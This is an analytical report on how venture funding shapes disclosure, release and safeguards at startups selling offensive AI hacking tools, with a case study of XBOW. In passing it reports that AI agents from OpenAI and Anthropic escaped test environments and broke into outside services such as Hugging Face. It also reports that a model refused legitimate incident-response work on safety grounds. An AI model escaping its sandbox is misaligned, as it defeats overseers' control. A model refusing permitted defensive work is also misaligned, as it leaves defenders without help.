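# Venture capital and offensive AI: how funding shapes disclosure, release and safeguards, and which controls have worked

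## What is being sold, and how venture capital works

Offensive AI capability is the ability of an AI system to find, chain and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help. Startups have been building products around it since about 2024. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies hoping to sell them years later at a large profit, have financed these startups heavily. Five of them announced about $700m in new funding between March and October 2026. Spyware makers, dealers in software flaws and developers of hacking toolkits were selling the means of breaking into computers long before AI could do much of the work. Governments and technology companies have tried to restrain these sellers with blacklists, sanctions, lawsuits and export licences.

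### The goods and their sellers

Most of the new money went to automated penetration testing. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised in order to find its weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M* (2026) describes such tests as expensive and often weeks long. XBOW, a Seattle startup, and its competitors instead sell AI systems that attack a customer's software or network almost continuously. *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network* (Dina, 2026) reported a $250m round for one competitor, Horizon3, in August 2026. The Dutch firm Hadrian raised $40m in October, according to *Amsterdam's Hadrian raises $40M for AI-powered offensive security* (Stanciuc, 2026).

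Security testers have long automated their work with attack frameworks such as Metasploit, which bundle exploits (code that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access) with the means to deliver them, and with scanners such as Nessus, which look for known weaknesses without exploiting them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains how the AI products differ. An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to hacking tools and returns the results. A prompt sets the goal and the model works out the steps. Nessus and Metasploit give much the same result each time they run, while an agent may take a different route on every attempt, may reach systems nobody had in mind, and needs far less skill from its user. The paper concedes that each of these properties has precedents,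 but claims that no earlier class of tool had all of them at once, so that, for example, the scarce expertise that once offset unpredictable behaviour is no longer needed.

Some startups sell AI tools for cyberattacks, but only to governments. Twenty, a Virginia company that builds AI tools for American military and intelligence operators, is the most open about it. Its chief executive told Axios that the company exists "to industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). Cathedral, a newer firm with similar customers, started with $160m and a valuation of $1.4bn, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026).

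Spyware gives a remote operator secret access to a person's device. The best-known seller is NSO Group of Israel, which makes the Pegasus phone spyware. A modern phone has several layers of protection, so a vendor usually needs a chain of exploits, one for each layer, and often buys some of them. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, distinguishes exploit brokers from resellers. Exploit brokers buy single flaws or exploits from researchers and sell them on, sometimes through a series of other brokers. The Russian firm Operation Zero, for example, deals in zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Resellers repackage a finished product with training and technical support and find new customers for it. The Italian reseller RCS Lab helped sell the products of Hacking Team, another Italian company, to government agencies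 in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Much of the study relies on anonymous interviews, because these businesses publish almost nothing.

### Why one system serves owner and intruder

Suppose a small online bookshop shows each customer a receipt at a web address that ends in the order number. A customer with order 1041 types 1040 instead and sees a stranger's receipt, because the programmer forgot to check who was requesting the page. An AI agent pointed at the shop could find this flaw without help by opening an account, buying a book, noticing the number in the address, trying the previous one, and recording that the page opened.

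When the shopkeeper requests the test, it ends with a report and a repair of a few lines. An intruder would have the agent continue to orders 1039, 1038 and the rest, collecting every customer's name and address. The agent takes the same steps in both cases up to the second receipt. The difference is whether the person using it has permission, which the agent cannot determine from the website. The product is dual-use in the sense that it can protect or attack, depending on who uses it and on what target.

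A seller can try to verify that a customer has permission to use the software on a site. It might ask the customer to place a particular file there, which only someone who controls the site could do. That would stop a casual intruder, but not someone who runs a copy of the software on their own machine with the check removed.

### Disclosure, release and safeguards

Three decisions by the seller largely settle how much harm such a product can do.

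Disclosure is a firm's decision about what to tell, and to whom, about the flaws its system finds, the abilities the system has and the incidents it causes. Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish flaws at once so that defenders must act (full disclosure), or to tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline (coordinated disclosure). Happe and colleagues point out that AI agents fit this scheme badly. Someone who writes an exploit for one program can warn that program's maker and wait for the repair, but someone who builds an agent that can attack almost anything has nobody in particular to warn. Incidents raise a different problem, since often only the firm knows of them. Agents from the AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments during evaluations of hacking ability and broke into outside services. A young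 company in the middle of a funding round might prefer to keep such an incident quiet.

Release is the decision about who can get the product, which may be anyone who wants to download it, anyone who pays, or a short list of approved users. The strictest arrangement short of secrecy is structured access. The system stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an interface where the developer can monitor and log use and refuse requests. Open-weight models are at the other extreme, since anyone can download and run their files. Their developers often build in refusals, but users can remove them, and a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

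Safeguards are measures a seller takes to limit misuse, such as vetting customers, demanding proof of authorisation, keeping logs and blocking certain functions. Their value depends on whom they are meant to stop. Requiring a person to approve each step of an attack protects an honest tester from accidents, but a criminal will click "approve". Safeguards can also stop working without any change to the tool itself. A toolmaker may restrict an agent adequately for the model inside it, and a user may then swap in a stronger model that gets round the restriction. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to investigate because the Anthropic model they preferred refused the work on safety grounds.

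### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, and its general partners decide where to invest the money. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) is the standard account of how they decide. It surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms in late 2015 and early 2016. The survey predates the AI boom and probably over-represents successful firms, but the structure it describes has not changed much. A fund typically lasts ten years and can be extended by up to three. The general partners receive their share of the profit only when they return money to the limited partners, so each company has to reach an exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market listing, within that period. The average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four.

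Startups raise venture capital in stages, called rounds. XBOW, which began in January 2024, raised $75m in June 2025 and $120m in March 2026. Each round sets a valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by what the new investors paid for their share. XBOW (2026) put its March valuation at just over $1bn, so $120m bought a little under 12% (assuming, as is usual, that the valuation includes the new money). In early rounds, the valuation often follows from the sum invested and the stake the investor wants, and about half of the investors in the survey set it this way. An investor who puts in $10m and wants 20% has valued the company at $50m, whatever its revenue.

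A company's valuation is based on the price negotiated for a small share of it, and is not money that anyone can spend. Over 90% of the investors Gompers and colleagues surveyed thought that private companies valued above $1bn were overvalued, including those who owned shares in them. Valuations can also change quickly. Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.2bn, a fifth more than the company had announced a month earlier.

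Investors get rights in return for their money. When the investment firm DFJ Growth co-led XBOW's March round, one of its venture partners, Ramin Sayar, joined the board of directors, which can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Venture investors say board control is one of the terms they are least willing to negotiate, though the survey shows a wide difference by industry. Health investors hardly negotiate on it, while investors in information technology, the nearest category to security startups, are close to "somewhat flexible". Investors also influence companies through ordinary contact. Some 60% of the investors surveyed dealt with a new portfolio company at least weekly, and they reported introducing customers to 69% of their companies, which gives them some say, at least informally, in who those customers are.

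Most of the returns come from very few companies. The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, gives a stylised portfolio of 100 investments of $1m each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. (The article puts the total at $260m, but these figures add up to $217m.) The five best companies return $122m. The other 95 cost $95m and return $95m, so without the top five the fund would only break even after a decade. The results investors reported in the survey are less extreme. About a quarter of exits lost money and 9% returned more than ten times the investment. Listings made up 15% of exits, acquisitions 53% and failures 32%, though several investors admitted that some of the acquisitions were really failures.

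What this means for one company depends on the size of the fund behind it. Take a fund of $500m that aims to return three times its money, a little less than the 3.5 times that firms in the survey advertised to their backers on average. Leaving fees aside, it needs $1.5bn. Suppose it holds 15% of a security startup and the startup sells for $2bn, Horizon3's valuation in August 2026:

0.15 × $2bn = $300m

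That is a fifth of the target, so the fund needs five such results, or one company worth $10bn. A sale at $300m could make the founders rich but would bring the fund only $45m, or 3% of what it needs. The 15% stake is realistic. Firms in the survey aimed for 23% on average, and a fund that buys 23% and does not invest in three later rounds, in which the company sells 10%, 10% and 20% of itself, is left with just under 15%. This dilution is one reason investors are less willing to compromise on the right to take part in later rounds than on any other term.

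The median fund in the survey was far smaller, at $120m, and a $300m payout would provide nearly all of a threefold return for a fund of that size. The pressure to become enormous is therefore greatest on companies that have taken large sums from large funds at high valuations, including several of the AI security startups of 2026.

### Other kinds of investor

Private equity firms also invest through funds with a limited life, but they mostly buy mature companies, often outright and partly with borrowed money. NSO Group has had owners of this kind. Private equity firms look for annual returns of 20 to 25%, while venture investors require 31% on average. Over six years, money grows about fivefold at the venture rate and a little over threefold at 22%. A private equity owner can therefore do well from a company that only keeps its customers and grows steadily. If it has a controlling stake,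 it can also order a change of policy, whereas a venture investor with one board seat has to argue for it.

Lenders want interest and repayment, and gain nothing from a very profitable exit. They therefore worry about events that interrupt a borrower's income, such as losing a large customer or a government banning sales, and they act through the conditions of the loan.

Large companies also invest through their own venture arms. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $35 Million Series C Funding* (2026) lists the venture arms of Samsung, the chipmaker Nvidia, the consultancy Accenture and the security company SentinelOne among XBOW's backers. Such investors may want the technology or a commercial partnership as much as profit. Samsung's IT services company uses XBOW's product.

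State-linked funds invest for a government's purposes. The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent non-profit, and it receives about $100m of public money a year (German, 2025, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*). Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, measures success by "pilots and adoptions", meaning that government users try a product and then keep it. Slides from the National Academies describe it as a strategic investor that takes modest stakes and is "not a Venture Capital firm". Its staff attend portfolio companies' board meetings as observers, according to a job notice published by the NVCA, the American venture capital association, whereas a venture investor usually wants a vote.

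In-Q-Tel has more influence than the size of its stakes would suggest. It questions companies about their technology for months, and private investors take its approval as a sign of quality. In-Q-Tel estimates that they invest about $40 for every dollar it puts in. The venture firm General Catalyst has invested in several companies after In-Q-Tel did, and Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development* (2026) names both among Twenty's early backers. This kind of public money can also lead a company to disclose less. In-Q-Tel announces most but not all of its investments, and the head of one company it backed, which makes a radio worn on a tooth, told German that he could not name his buyers.

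### When a lever has worked

A lever is any outside means of changing a firm's behaviour: a blacklist, a lawsuit, a licence requirement, an investor's veto. People often call one a success on the strength of a single visible effect, usually a firm in financial trouble. A lever has worked in the full sense only if four things are true:

1. It cut the firm's money or customers.
2. It changed the firm's conduct, for instance whom it sells to, what it reports or which safeguards it runs.
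3. It reduced abuse, meaning fewer people or organisations suffered unlawful intrusion.
4. The trade did not simply move elsewhere.

A firm that loses its respectable customers may behave worse, because the remaining buyers do not mind its reputation. An investor's veto, by contrast, can change a firm's conduct without reducing its sales.

Filings, layoffs and court records show whether a firm lost money. Its conduct is harder to judge from outside because the firm itself is usually the main source of information. Abuse is even harder to assess because spyware is built for stealth and most victims never learn of it, so a fall in known cases may mean less spying or better concealment.

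As for displacement, Roberts and colleagues describe "stepping stone" jurisdictions, countries with permissive rules through which companies route spyware and exploits to buyers elsewhere. They find that resellers often set up in such places. A sanction on one vendor may leave its engineers, suppliers and customers free to resume business under another name. A measure can also pass all four parts and still do damage if it restricts defenders too. In 2013, governments agreed on export controls for intrusion software. Security researchers complained that these controls obstructed the routine sharing of information about flaws across borders, and the United States declined to apply them as first written.

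## How venture funding can change disclosure, release and safeguards

Blacklists and lawsuits affect firms that already have commercial reasons for deciding what to disclose, how widely to sell and whether to check their customers. Venture funding changes those reasons, sometimes favouring speed and publicity over the interests of third parties, and sometimes favouring caution.

### Pressures toward publicity and fast sales

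A startup that sells automated penetration tests must convince buyers that its system finds flaws people miss. The best proof is to find a flaw in widely used software and announce it under the startup's name. An announcement costs little and reaches both customers and investors. One would therefore expect these firms to disclose many flaws, mostly in famous products, and to time the announcements to launches and funding rounds. Obscure software would get less attention, even when its flaws matter as much.

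Whether this does harm depends largely on the timing. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software maker that chooses when to release a fix and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The maker pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its users' losses from attacks, so it typically takes longer than it should. A publication deadline makes delay more expensive for the maker, because attackers learn of the flaw once the deadline passes. The public body therefore shortens the secret period to get the fix released sooner. More time does not always produce a better fix.

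A startup that sets disclosure deadlines can serve the same purpose, but the public body in the model considers everyone's losses when it picks the date. A startup gains from the announcement and loses almost nothing if users are slow to install the fix, so it may publish too early, or in too much detail, when it is about to raise money.

Pressure to grow discourages companies from vetting customers. Checks take time and require documents, so some customers, most of them honest, will go elsewhere. Investors value a young company largely on how fast its sales are rising, so losing those customers also lowers its valuation. At 20 times annual revenue, turning away a customer worth $50,000 a year takes $1m off the valuation. Companies are therefore likely to offer quick online sign-up, with a tick-box in place of proof of authorisation. Checks would be weakest for small customers, where an hour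 of a reviewer's time can cost more than the sale brings in.

Claiming to have powerful AI helps a firm raise money, and investors may do little to test the claim. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), written after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, argues that venture firms rush their checks and rely on each other's because they want a reputation for being easy on founders. A firm that reports an incident can lose its funding round, while a rival that kept quiet closes one. The pressure to stay quiet probably depends on the type of incident. A firm might even advertise that its agent broke out of a test environment, because this demonstrates ability. It has more reason to hide incidents that don't, such as a customer's misuse of the product or a leak of stored test results.

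The largest body of evidence on such deception concerns fraud. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 614 cases involving American venture-backed startups, and a revised version covers 654. Among newly listed companies, venture-backed ones were 4.4 percentage points more likely than similar companies to face a class-action suit within two years, a difference equal to 54% of the average rate. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. Fraud was also more common among startups that first raised money when valuations in their industry were high, as they have been for AI security firms. The cases include allegations that courts dismissed, and only 1.85% of startups that raised at least $10m had a detected case. Fraud is therefore still rare at founder-controlled firms. Exaggeration that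 stops short of fraud is presumably more common, but it seldom ends in a lawsuit.

*Beyond Funding* (Gurun, Liu and Xiao, 2025) compared apps from startups that took money from Google's venture arm in Google's store with the same apps in Apple's. After the investment, reviews complaining of bugs fell by 77% in Google's store relative to Apple's, although the apps had not improved. The paper attributes the drop to selective removal of reviews. This is unusually direct evidence that an investor's money can change what the public learns about a product's faults, but the mechanism requires the investor to own the store where the reviews appear.

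Misuse mainly harms outsiders. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes an implicit bargain between venture investors and founders. A founder has only one company and so would rather be more careful than a fund that holds many. To persuade founders to take large risks, investors offer them early cash for some of their shares, job security in bad times and a soft landing if the company fails. Other people who bear the risk have no say in this bargain. In offensive AI, they include the owners of any system that a customer or thief attacks with the product. A victim may never learn which tool the intruder used, and Happe and colleagues argue that responsibility is spread across the user, the toolmaker and the maker of the underlying model. Such a firm is likely to spend freely on safeguards for its customers, such as stopping the agent from crashing a live database,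 and much less on safeguards for strangers.

The last pressure comes from the limited life of the fund. As an exit approaches, the company has a reason to raise revenue quickly, because a buyer or the stock market will price it on its recent revenue. It could sell to customers it had turned away, such as foreign governments and resellers, or offer a cheap plan without checks. If this pressure affects firms, we would expect them to loosen their rules in the last year or two before an exit, since the consequences would mostly surface after the investors had left.

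### Pressures toward caution

A bank that lets a startup's AI agent attack its network will want to know what the agent might do and who can see the results, so its purchasing staff ask the startup for an independent audit, logs and a way to stop a test. The startup pays for most of this once and can show the same audit to the next bank. Startups that depend on large, regulated customers are therefore likely to have better safeguards than those that sell to anyone with a credit card.

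*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) offers some support for this. It uses a survey of 225 AI startups from early 2021, about 45% of which had a data-sharing arrangement with a large technology company. Those startups were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business because of their ethical principles, a large difference given that only 23% of all respondents had ever done so. However, only 6% of the startups approached took part, and technology companies may prefer partners that already have principles. Data-sharing partners are also not quite customers, and a customer's audit protects the customer. A bank, for example, has little reason to ask who else is buying the product, though that question matters most to third parties.

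Liability insurance can make a firm bear some of the costs its products impose on outsiders. An insurer that would have to pay if a victim sued has reason to ask about customer checks and logs before selling a policy, and to charge less to firms that have them. The firm then faces a premium this year instead of a possible lawsuit in five years, when it may no longer exist. This depends on the law making the seller liable and on what the policy covers, since an insurer that excludes attacks by states has no reason to ask about government customers.

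Venture firms also have reputations to protect. In *Disciplining Delegated Monitors*, Tian, Udell and Yu (2015) found that when venture firms failed to prevent fraud at companies they took public, their later dealings with their own backers, other venture firms and the banks that arrange listings changed, apparently because these partners now saw them as poor monitors. The data end in 2005, before investors began giving founders so much control. Dyck and colleagues found no such penalty for founders, who started as many venture-backed companies after a fraud case as similar founders without one. Investors also risk litigation. About a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*.

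In Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026), 73% of 56 venture investors thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. The organisers campaign for such practices, and the respondents may well share their views. Evidence on what investors do is more useful. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of academic work, reports that startups gained no measurable benefit from adopting an ethics policy alone, but investors seemed to reward those that also took costlier steps, such as seeking expert advice or training staff.

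An acquirer inspects a company's contracts and incident history because it inherits any problems in them. Ropes & Gray's *Cybersecurity private equity firms sharpen their focus* gives the example of Marriott, which was fined $23.8m in 2020 over a data breach that had begun at a hotel chain it bought. A founder who hopes to sell to a large security company therefore has a reason to keep logs and avoid disreputable customers, despite the temptation to broaden sales before an exit. The effect on price may be modest. Kroll's *Safeguarding Portfolio Value in Private Equity*, a survey by a firm that sells security services, gives an average cost of $2.1m for deals disrupted by cyber incidents, about a tenth of one per cent of a $2bn exit. However, the survey covers ordinary breaches at companies owned by private equity, and a buyer might react more strongly to a record of selling attack tools to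 criminals.

Finally, a firm can earn more by keeping access narrow. A government may pay extra for a capability its rivals cannot buy, and each additional user of an attack method makes defenders more likely to notice and block it. Such a firm would have few customers, high prices and strict control over copies of its product, but it would not necessarily be careful in other respects. Its customers may be abusive, and it has a strong reason never to report the flaws it finds, because a repaired flaw is worth nothing to them.

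### An illustrative vetting decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A startup has a 5% chance of a $2bn exit and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is $100m. If it vets its customers it loses some sales, and the chance falls to 4.5%, or $90m. Vetting prevents $40m of expected harm to other people, of which the startup would have had to pay 10%, through lawsuits for instance. From the owners' point of view, vetting brings:

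$4m of harm avoided − $10m of exit value lost = −$6m

The owners skip vetting because it would lose them $6m, although the net gain to everyone combined would be $40m − $10m = $30m. If large customers insist on audited suppliers and their business adds $8m to the firm's expected value, the owners gain −$6m + $8m = $2m from vetting, so they vet.

The example assumes that the owners care only about expected money, that the checks themselves cost nothing to run, and that everyone knows how much harm they prevent. It also counts the exit price as real value to society. Changing one figure at a time, and leaving out the audited customers except in the last row, the firm becomes indifferent between vetting and not vetting at these points:

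| Figure | In the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm the firm pays for | 10% | 25% |
| Harm that vetting prevents | $40m | $100m |
| Chance of the exit with vetting | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Size of the exit | $2bn | $800m |
| Extra value of audited customers | none | $6m |

Legal liability is a weaker remedy than the first row suggests, because a startup that fails cannot pay damages. Suppose that vetting would prevent all of the harm and that the firm could pay only if it reached its exit. Even if the law held it liable for everything, its expected damages from skipping the checks would be 5% of $40m, or $2m, and it would still skip them. A compulsory insurance premium would have more effect, because the firm has to pay it whether or not it later succeeds.

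Society's $30m gain is also uncertain. If three quarters of the harm moved to a competitor that does not vet, the checks would prevent only $10m of harm, and the gain would disappear. But if the startup's lost sales went to equally good competitors, society would lose less than $10m from the lower chance of an exit, and the gain from vetting would be larger.

The example also doesn't show that venture funding is to blame. A family business certain to be worth $100m would face the same choice if vetting cut its value by a tenth. If vetting cut its value by only 3%, the business would lose $3m and save $4m, so it would vet. Venture funding matters if vetting does more damage to the small chance of an enormous exit than to an ordinary, profitable business. That seems plausible, since an enormous exit depends on very fast growth.

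### What competition does to spending on safety

The example has one firm, and most AI security startups have rivals and depend on a model from a larger laboratory. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement, though for AI products in general. One provider chooses how much to spend on making its model safe. It then bargains over fees with several competing firms that build products on the model. The firms decide how much safety work to add, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and each extra unit of safety work reduces accidents by less than the one before. If the provider does little, each firm brings its product to a safety level of

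k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b measures how much poor safety adds to the firm's own costs, A how strongly its profits respond to those costs, λ the price of safety work, and β how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases.

Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, because lower accident costs let a firm take business from its rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. With five firms whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β set at 1, the formulas give a level about 50% higher than the one the firms would choose together. The provider, by contrast, may spend too little, because it pays for work that benefits every firm and recovers only part of the gain through its fees. Adding competitors has a mixed effect, since they also reduce the profits that make safety work worth paying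 for.

All of this depends on b, which counts only the losses the firm itself bears. If a startup bears a tenth of the losses from its accidents and β is again 1, the formula gives a safety level of about 32% of what it would choose if it bore them all. Competition could therefore improve the protections that paying customers notice without making third parties any safer.

Regulators can impose larger fines, subsidise safety work or set a minimum standard. In Tsoy's model, none of these reduces total safety spending, although a very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, identical firms and fairly minor accidents, and it has no outside investors or exits. It also assumes that firms can always pay their fines, so it is a poor guide to a startup that will probably fail.

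### Evidence on funding and conduct

No published study seems to have tested whether venture funding changes disclosure, release or safeguards at firms that sell offensive security tools. The nearest substitute is a survey of startups by Bessen and colleagues, whose results on funding are weak and somewhat confusing. Funding raised before 2020 had no clear relation to whether a startup had ethical AI principles. Startups with institutional money from a Series A round (usually the first large round after seed funding) or later were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them, though few startups in the sample had raised a Series A. The paper's abstract lists institutional funding among the things that make principles more likely, but the regressions support this only for startups that had both kinds of funding. There was also little sign that funding affected costly decisions, such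 as refusing a customer or dropping data.

Having principles is a weak sign of restraint. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports a later and larger survey in which 59% of startups had them, almost the same as the 58% in 2021. Refusing a sale is a better sign, and on that measure the tie to a large technology company was the factor that mattered.

Security practice is the other area with some data. Thomas Murray (2026), which sells security-risk services, found that venture firms had weaker outer defences on average than private equity firms, and that the same was true of the portfolio companies it checked. Part of the gap must come from the companies' age and size. An investor told Dark Reading, a security news site, that his firm's pre-investment questions were often the first anyone had asked a founder about security. Founders of security startups have presumably thought about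 it before, but a breach at their companies could do more damage. A firm that tests other companies' networks may store a list of their unrepaired flaws, which a thief could use to attack all of them.

Investors could ask harder questions. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, Aran and Packin propose a voluntary code of investor diligence, with checks that vary by sector, arguing that venture firms are often best placed to see early warning signs. Investors following such a code might ask an offensive AI startup how many customers it has refused and why. The answers would also give researchers the record of refusals before and after each funding round that they need to study the effect of funding properly. Without those answers, outsiders can still compare the dates of published flaws with those of funding announcements, and watch for changes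 in who may sign up.

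## XBOW and the startups that sell automated penetration testing

Customers who buy an automated penetration test normally own the system being tested, so profit and safety should be easiest to reconcile in this part of the offensive AI business. XBOW is a useful example because it has published a lot about its methods, results and terms of sale, though much of this material is advertising.

Oege de Moor, who had earlier created GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, founded XBOW in January 2024. Several of the engineers who built Copilot joined him. Nico Waisman, a former security chief at the ride-hailing company Lyft, recruited professional hackers to train XBOW's system, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation*.

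### How XBOW finds and checks a flaw

The product tests web applications, which are websites and the programs behind them. A customer supplies an address and, usually, the login details of a test account. The system then works much like a team of human testers (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). A coordinator explores the site and assigns tasks to AI agents that each specialise in one class of flaw. The agents use tools that XBOW designed for language models, because the models are bad at using a human tester's browser and software.

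XBOW relies on models from the large AI laboratories and switches when a better one appears. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its own tests showed the model to be about as good at hacking exercises as its predecessor, o3. But when XBOW replaced the combination of Anthropic and Google models in its system with GPT-5, the system's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmarks rose from 55% to 79%, and the median number of steps to build an exploit fell from 24 to 17. XBOW had an interest in this result, since it gave much of the credit to the surrounding software, which it sells. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory that tests a model without such software can underestimate what buyers will be able to do with it, as OpenAI had warned about its own tests.

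Language models often report flaws that do not exist, and each false alarm wastes the customer's time. XBOW therefore runs a separate check, called a validator, on every finding. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the affected page in its own browser and checks whether the code runs. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an input such as a search box, XBOW tells its agents to send a command that makes the database wait briefly instead of one that deletes a table. A late reply proves the flaw without destroying data.

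Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, prefers validators that contain no language model, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Some of XBOW's validators contain one, however. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor put the rate of false findings at zero to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

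### Benchmarks and the HackerOne leaderboard

XBOW first tested its system on hacking exercises from outside providers such as PortSwigger, then on tests of its own. It asked penetration-testing firms to build 104 practice applications, each with a flaw that led to hidden text. De Moor (2024) reported in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that five professionals then had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The most senior solved 85% and the others 59% or less. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. Five people make a small sample, and a puzzle with a known flaw and a clear sign of success is easier to automate than a real website. XBOW released all 104 applications a month later so that others could repeat the test.

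It then looked for flaws in open-source programs, with access to their code. Outsiders asked how it would do against live systems whose code it could not see, so XBOW turned to HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. In these, organisations invite strangers to look for flaws in their systems and pay for valid reports. HackerOne also hosts disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing.

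HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of possible targets. In XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, Waisman describes software the firm wrote to score them on signs such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. The software also grouped near-identical sites by comparing text and screenshots, because a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others. By June 2025 XBOW was first in HackerOne's US ranking, ahead of every human.

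XBOW's detailed results are less flattering than its ranking. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When it published the figures, organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, mostly in disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but took no further action. Another 158 reports were new or awaiting review, 208 were duplicates of earlier reports, 209 were classed by HackerOne as "informative" and 36 were marked "not applicable". XBOW wrote in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, which is inconsistent with these figures. Duplicates are normal, however, and XBOW attributes many of the "informative" results to programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw.

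Programme owners graded 885 reports from the last 90 days, rating a third high or critical in severity and most of the others medium. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact, because they did not understand what an application was for. That was a fair judgement in mid-2025. SecurityWeek has since reported that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1.2m, or under $1,300 each.

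XBOW also advertised a system that needed "no human input", but its staff helped work out each programme's rules and read every report before submission. HackerOne's policy on automated tools required that review. After complaints about the ranking, HackerOne began to list companies separately from individuals. Both were modest rules from a private platform, but the review requirement directly governed how XBOW used its product.

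### What XBOW published around its funding rounds

The dates below come mostly from XBOW's own blog.

| Date | Publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2024 | First benchmark results | |
| 30 July 2024 | | $20m seed round, led by Sequoia Capital |
| 5 August 2024 | Comparison with human testers | |
| 11 September 2024 | Release of the 104 benchmarks | |
| 13 November to 20 December 2024 | Five articles on flaws in open-source software | |
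| 24 June 2025 | Leaderboard result; flaws in a Palo Alto Networks product | $75m Series B round |
| 30 June to 31 July 2025 | Eight more articles on flaws | |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 results | |
| 18 March 2026 | | $120m Series C round |

XBOW published three major announcements on 24 June 2025, presumably as a planned launch. That is ordinary publicity, and it does not show that the funding round affected what XBOW disclosed or when the makers of faulty software learned of the flaws. Investors must have agreed to the round before XBOW announced it, so they did not need that day's articles to persuade them. They could have watched XBOW climb the leaderboard.

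XBOW published nothing about flaws for six months after December 2024, then nine articles in under six weeks, starting on the day of the round. It may have saved the articles for the round, but it had also moved from open-source projects to companies' live systems, where it would need to wait for repairs and perhaps for permission to publish. Trade shows could also explain the timing. The July articles led up to Black Hat, a large security conference in early August where XBOW demonstrated its product, and the March 2026 round came a week before RSAC, another conference, where it had a stand.

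Even the quiet periods are hard to interpret. The three rounds in the table add up to $215m, but SecurityWeek gives a total of $237m as of March 2026. The missing $22m was probably a Series A round between the seed round and June 2025, though XBOW's blog has no announcement of one from those months. The five articles of late 2024 could have come just before that round, just after it, or nowhere near it. Settling this would require the dates on which XBOW reported each flaw, the maker released a fix and XBOW had its article ready. If an article was ready only long after the fix, and on the day of a funding round, that would be good evidence that fundraising set the timetable.

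There is better evidence that publicity helped XBOW raise money. De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties had brought in less than the system cost to run. XBOW said it was hunting bugs to test its product in real conditions, which is believable, but first place also became its main sales argument. De Moor cited it when he announced the $120m round nine months later. In the same company press release, Barry Schuler of DFJ Growth, which co-led the round, praised XBOW for proving both the technology and the demand for it. By then XBOW also had large corporate customers, so the ranking was one of several reasons to invest.

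At least one competitor has made a similar announcement. Shinobi, which also makes an AI penetration tester, announced that it had topped HackerOne's ranking of businesses in August 2026 and said it had never set out to do so. XBOW had said the same about its own first place.

### The competitors and what investors say they are buying

XBOW's valuation has risen quickly, but some of its competitors' valuations have risen faster. Horizon3.ai was valued at $650m in June 2025, and the company announced that its August 2026 round had tripled that to $2bn. Aikido, a Belgian company that sells AI penetration tests alongside other software security tools, quadrupled its valuation between January and December 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Belgium's Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*.

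| Company | Round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
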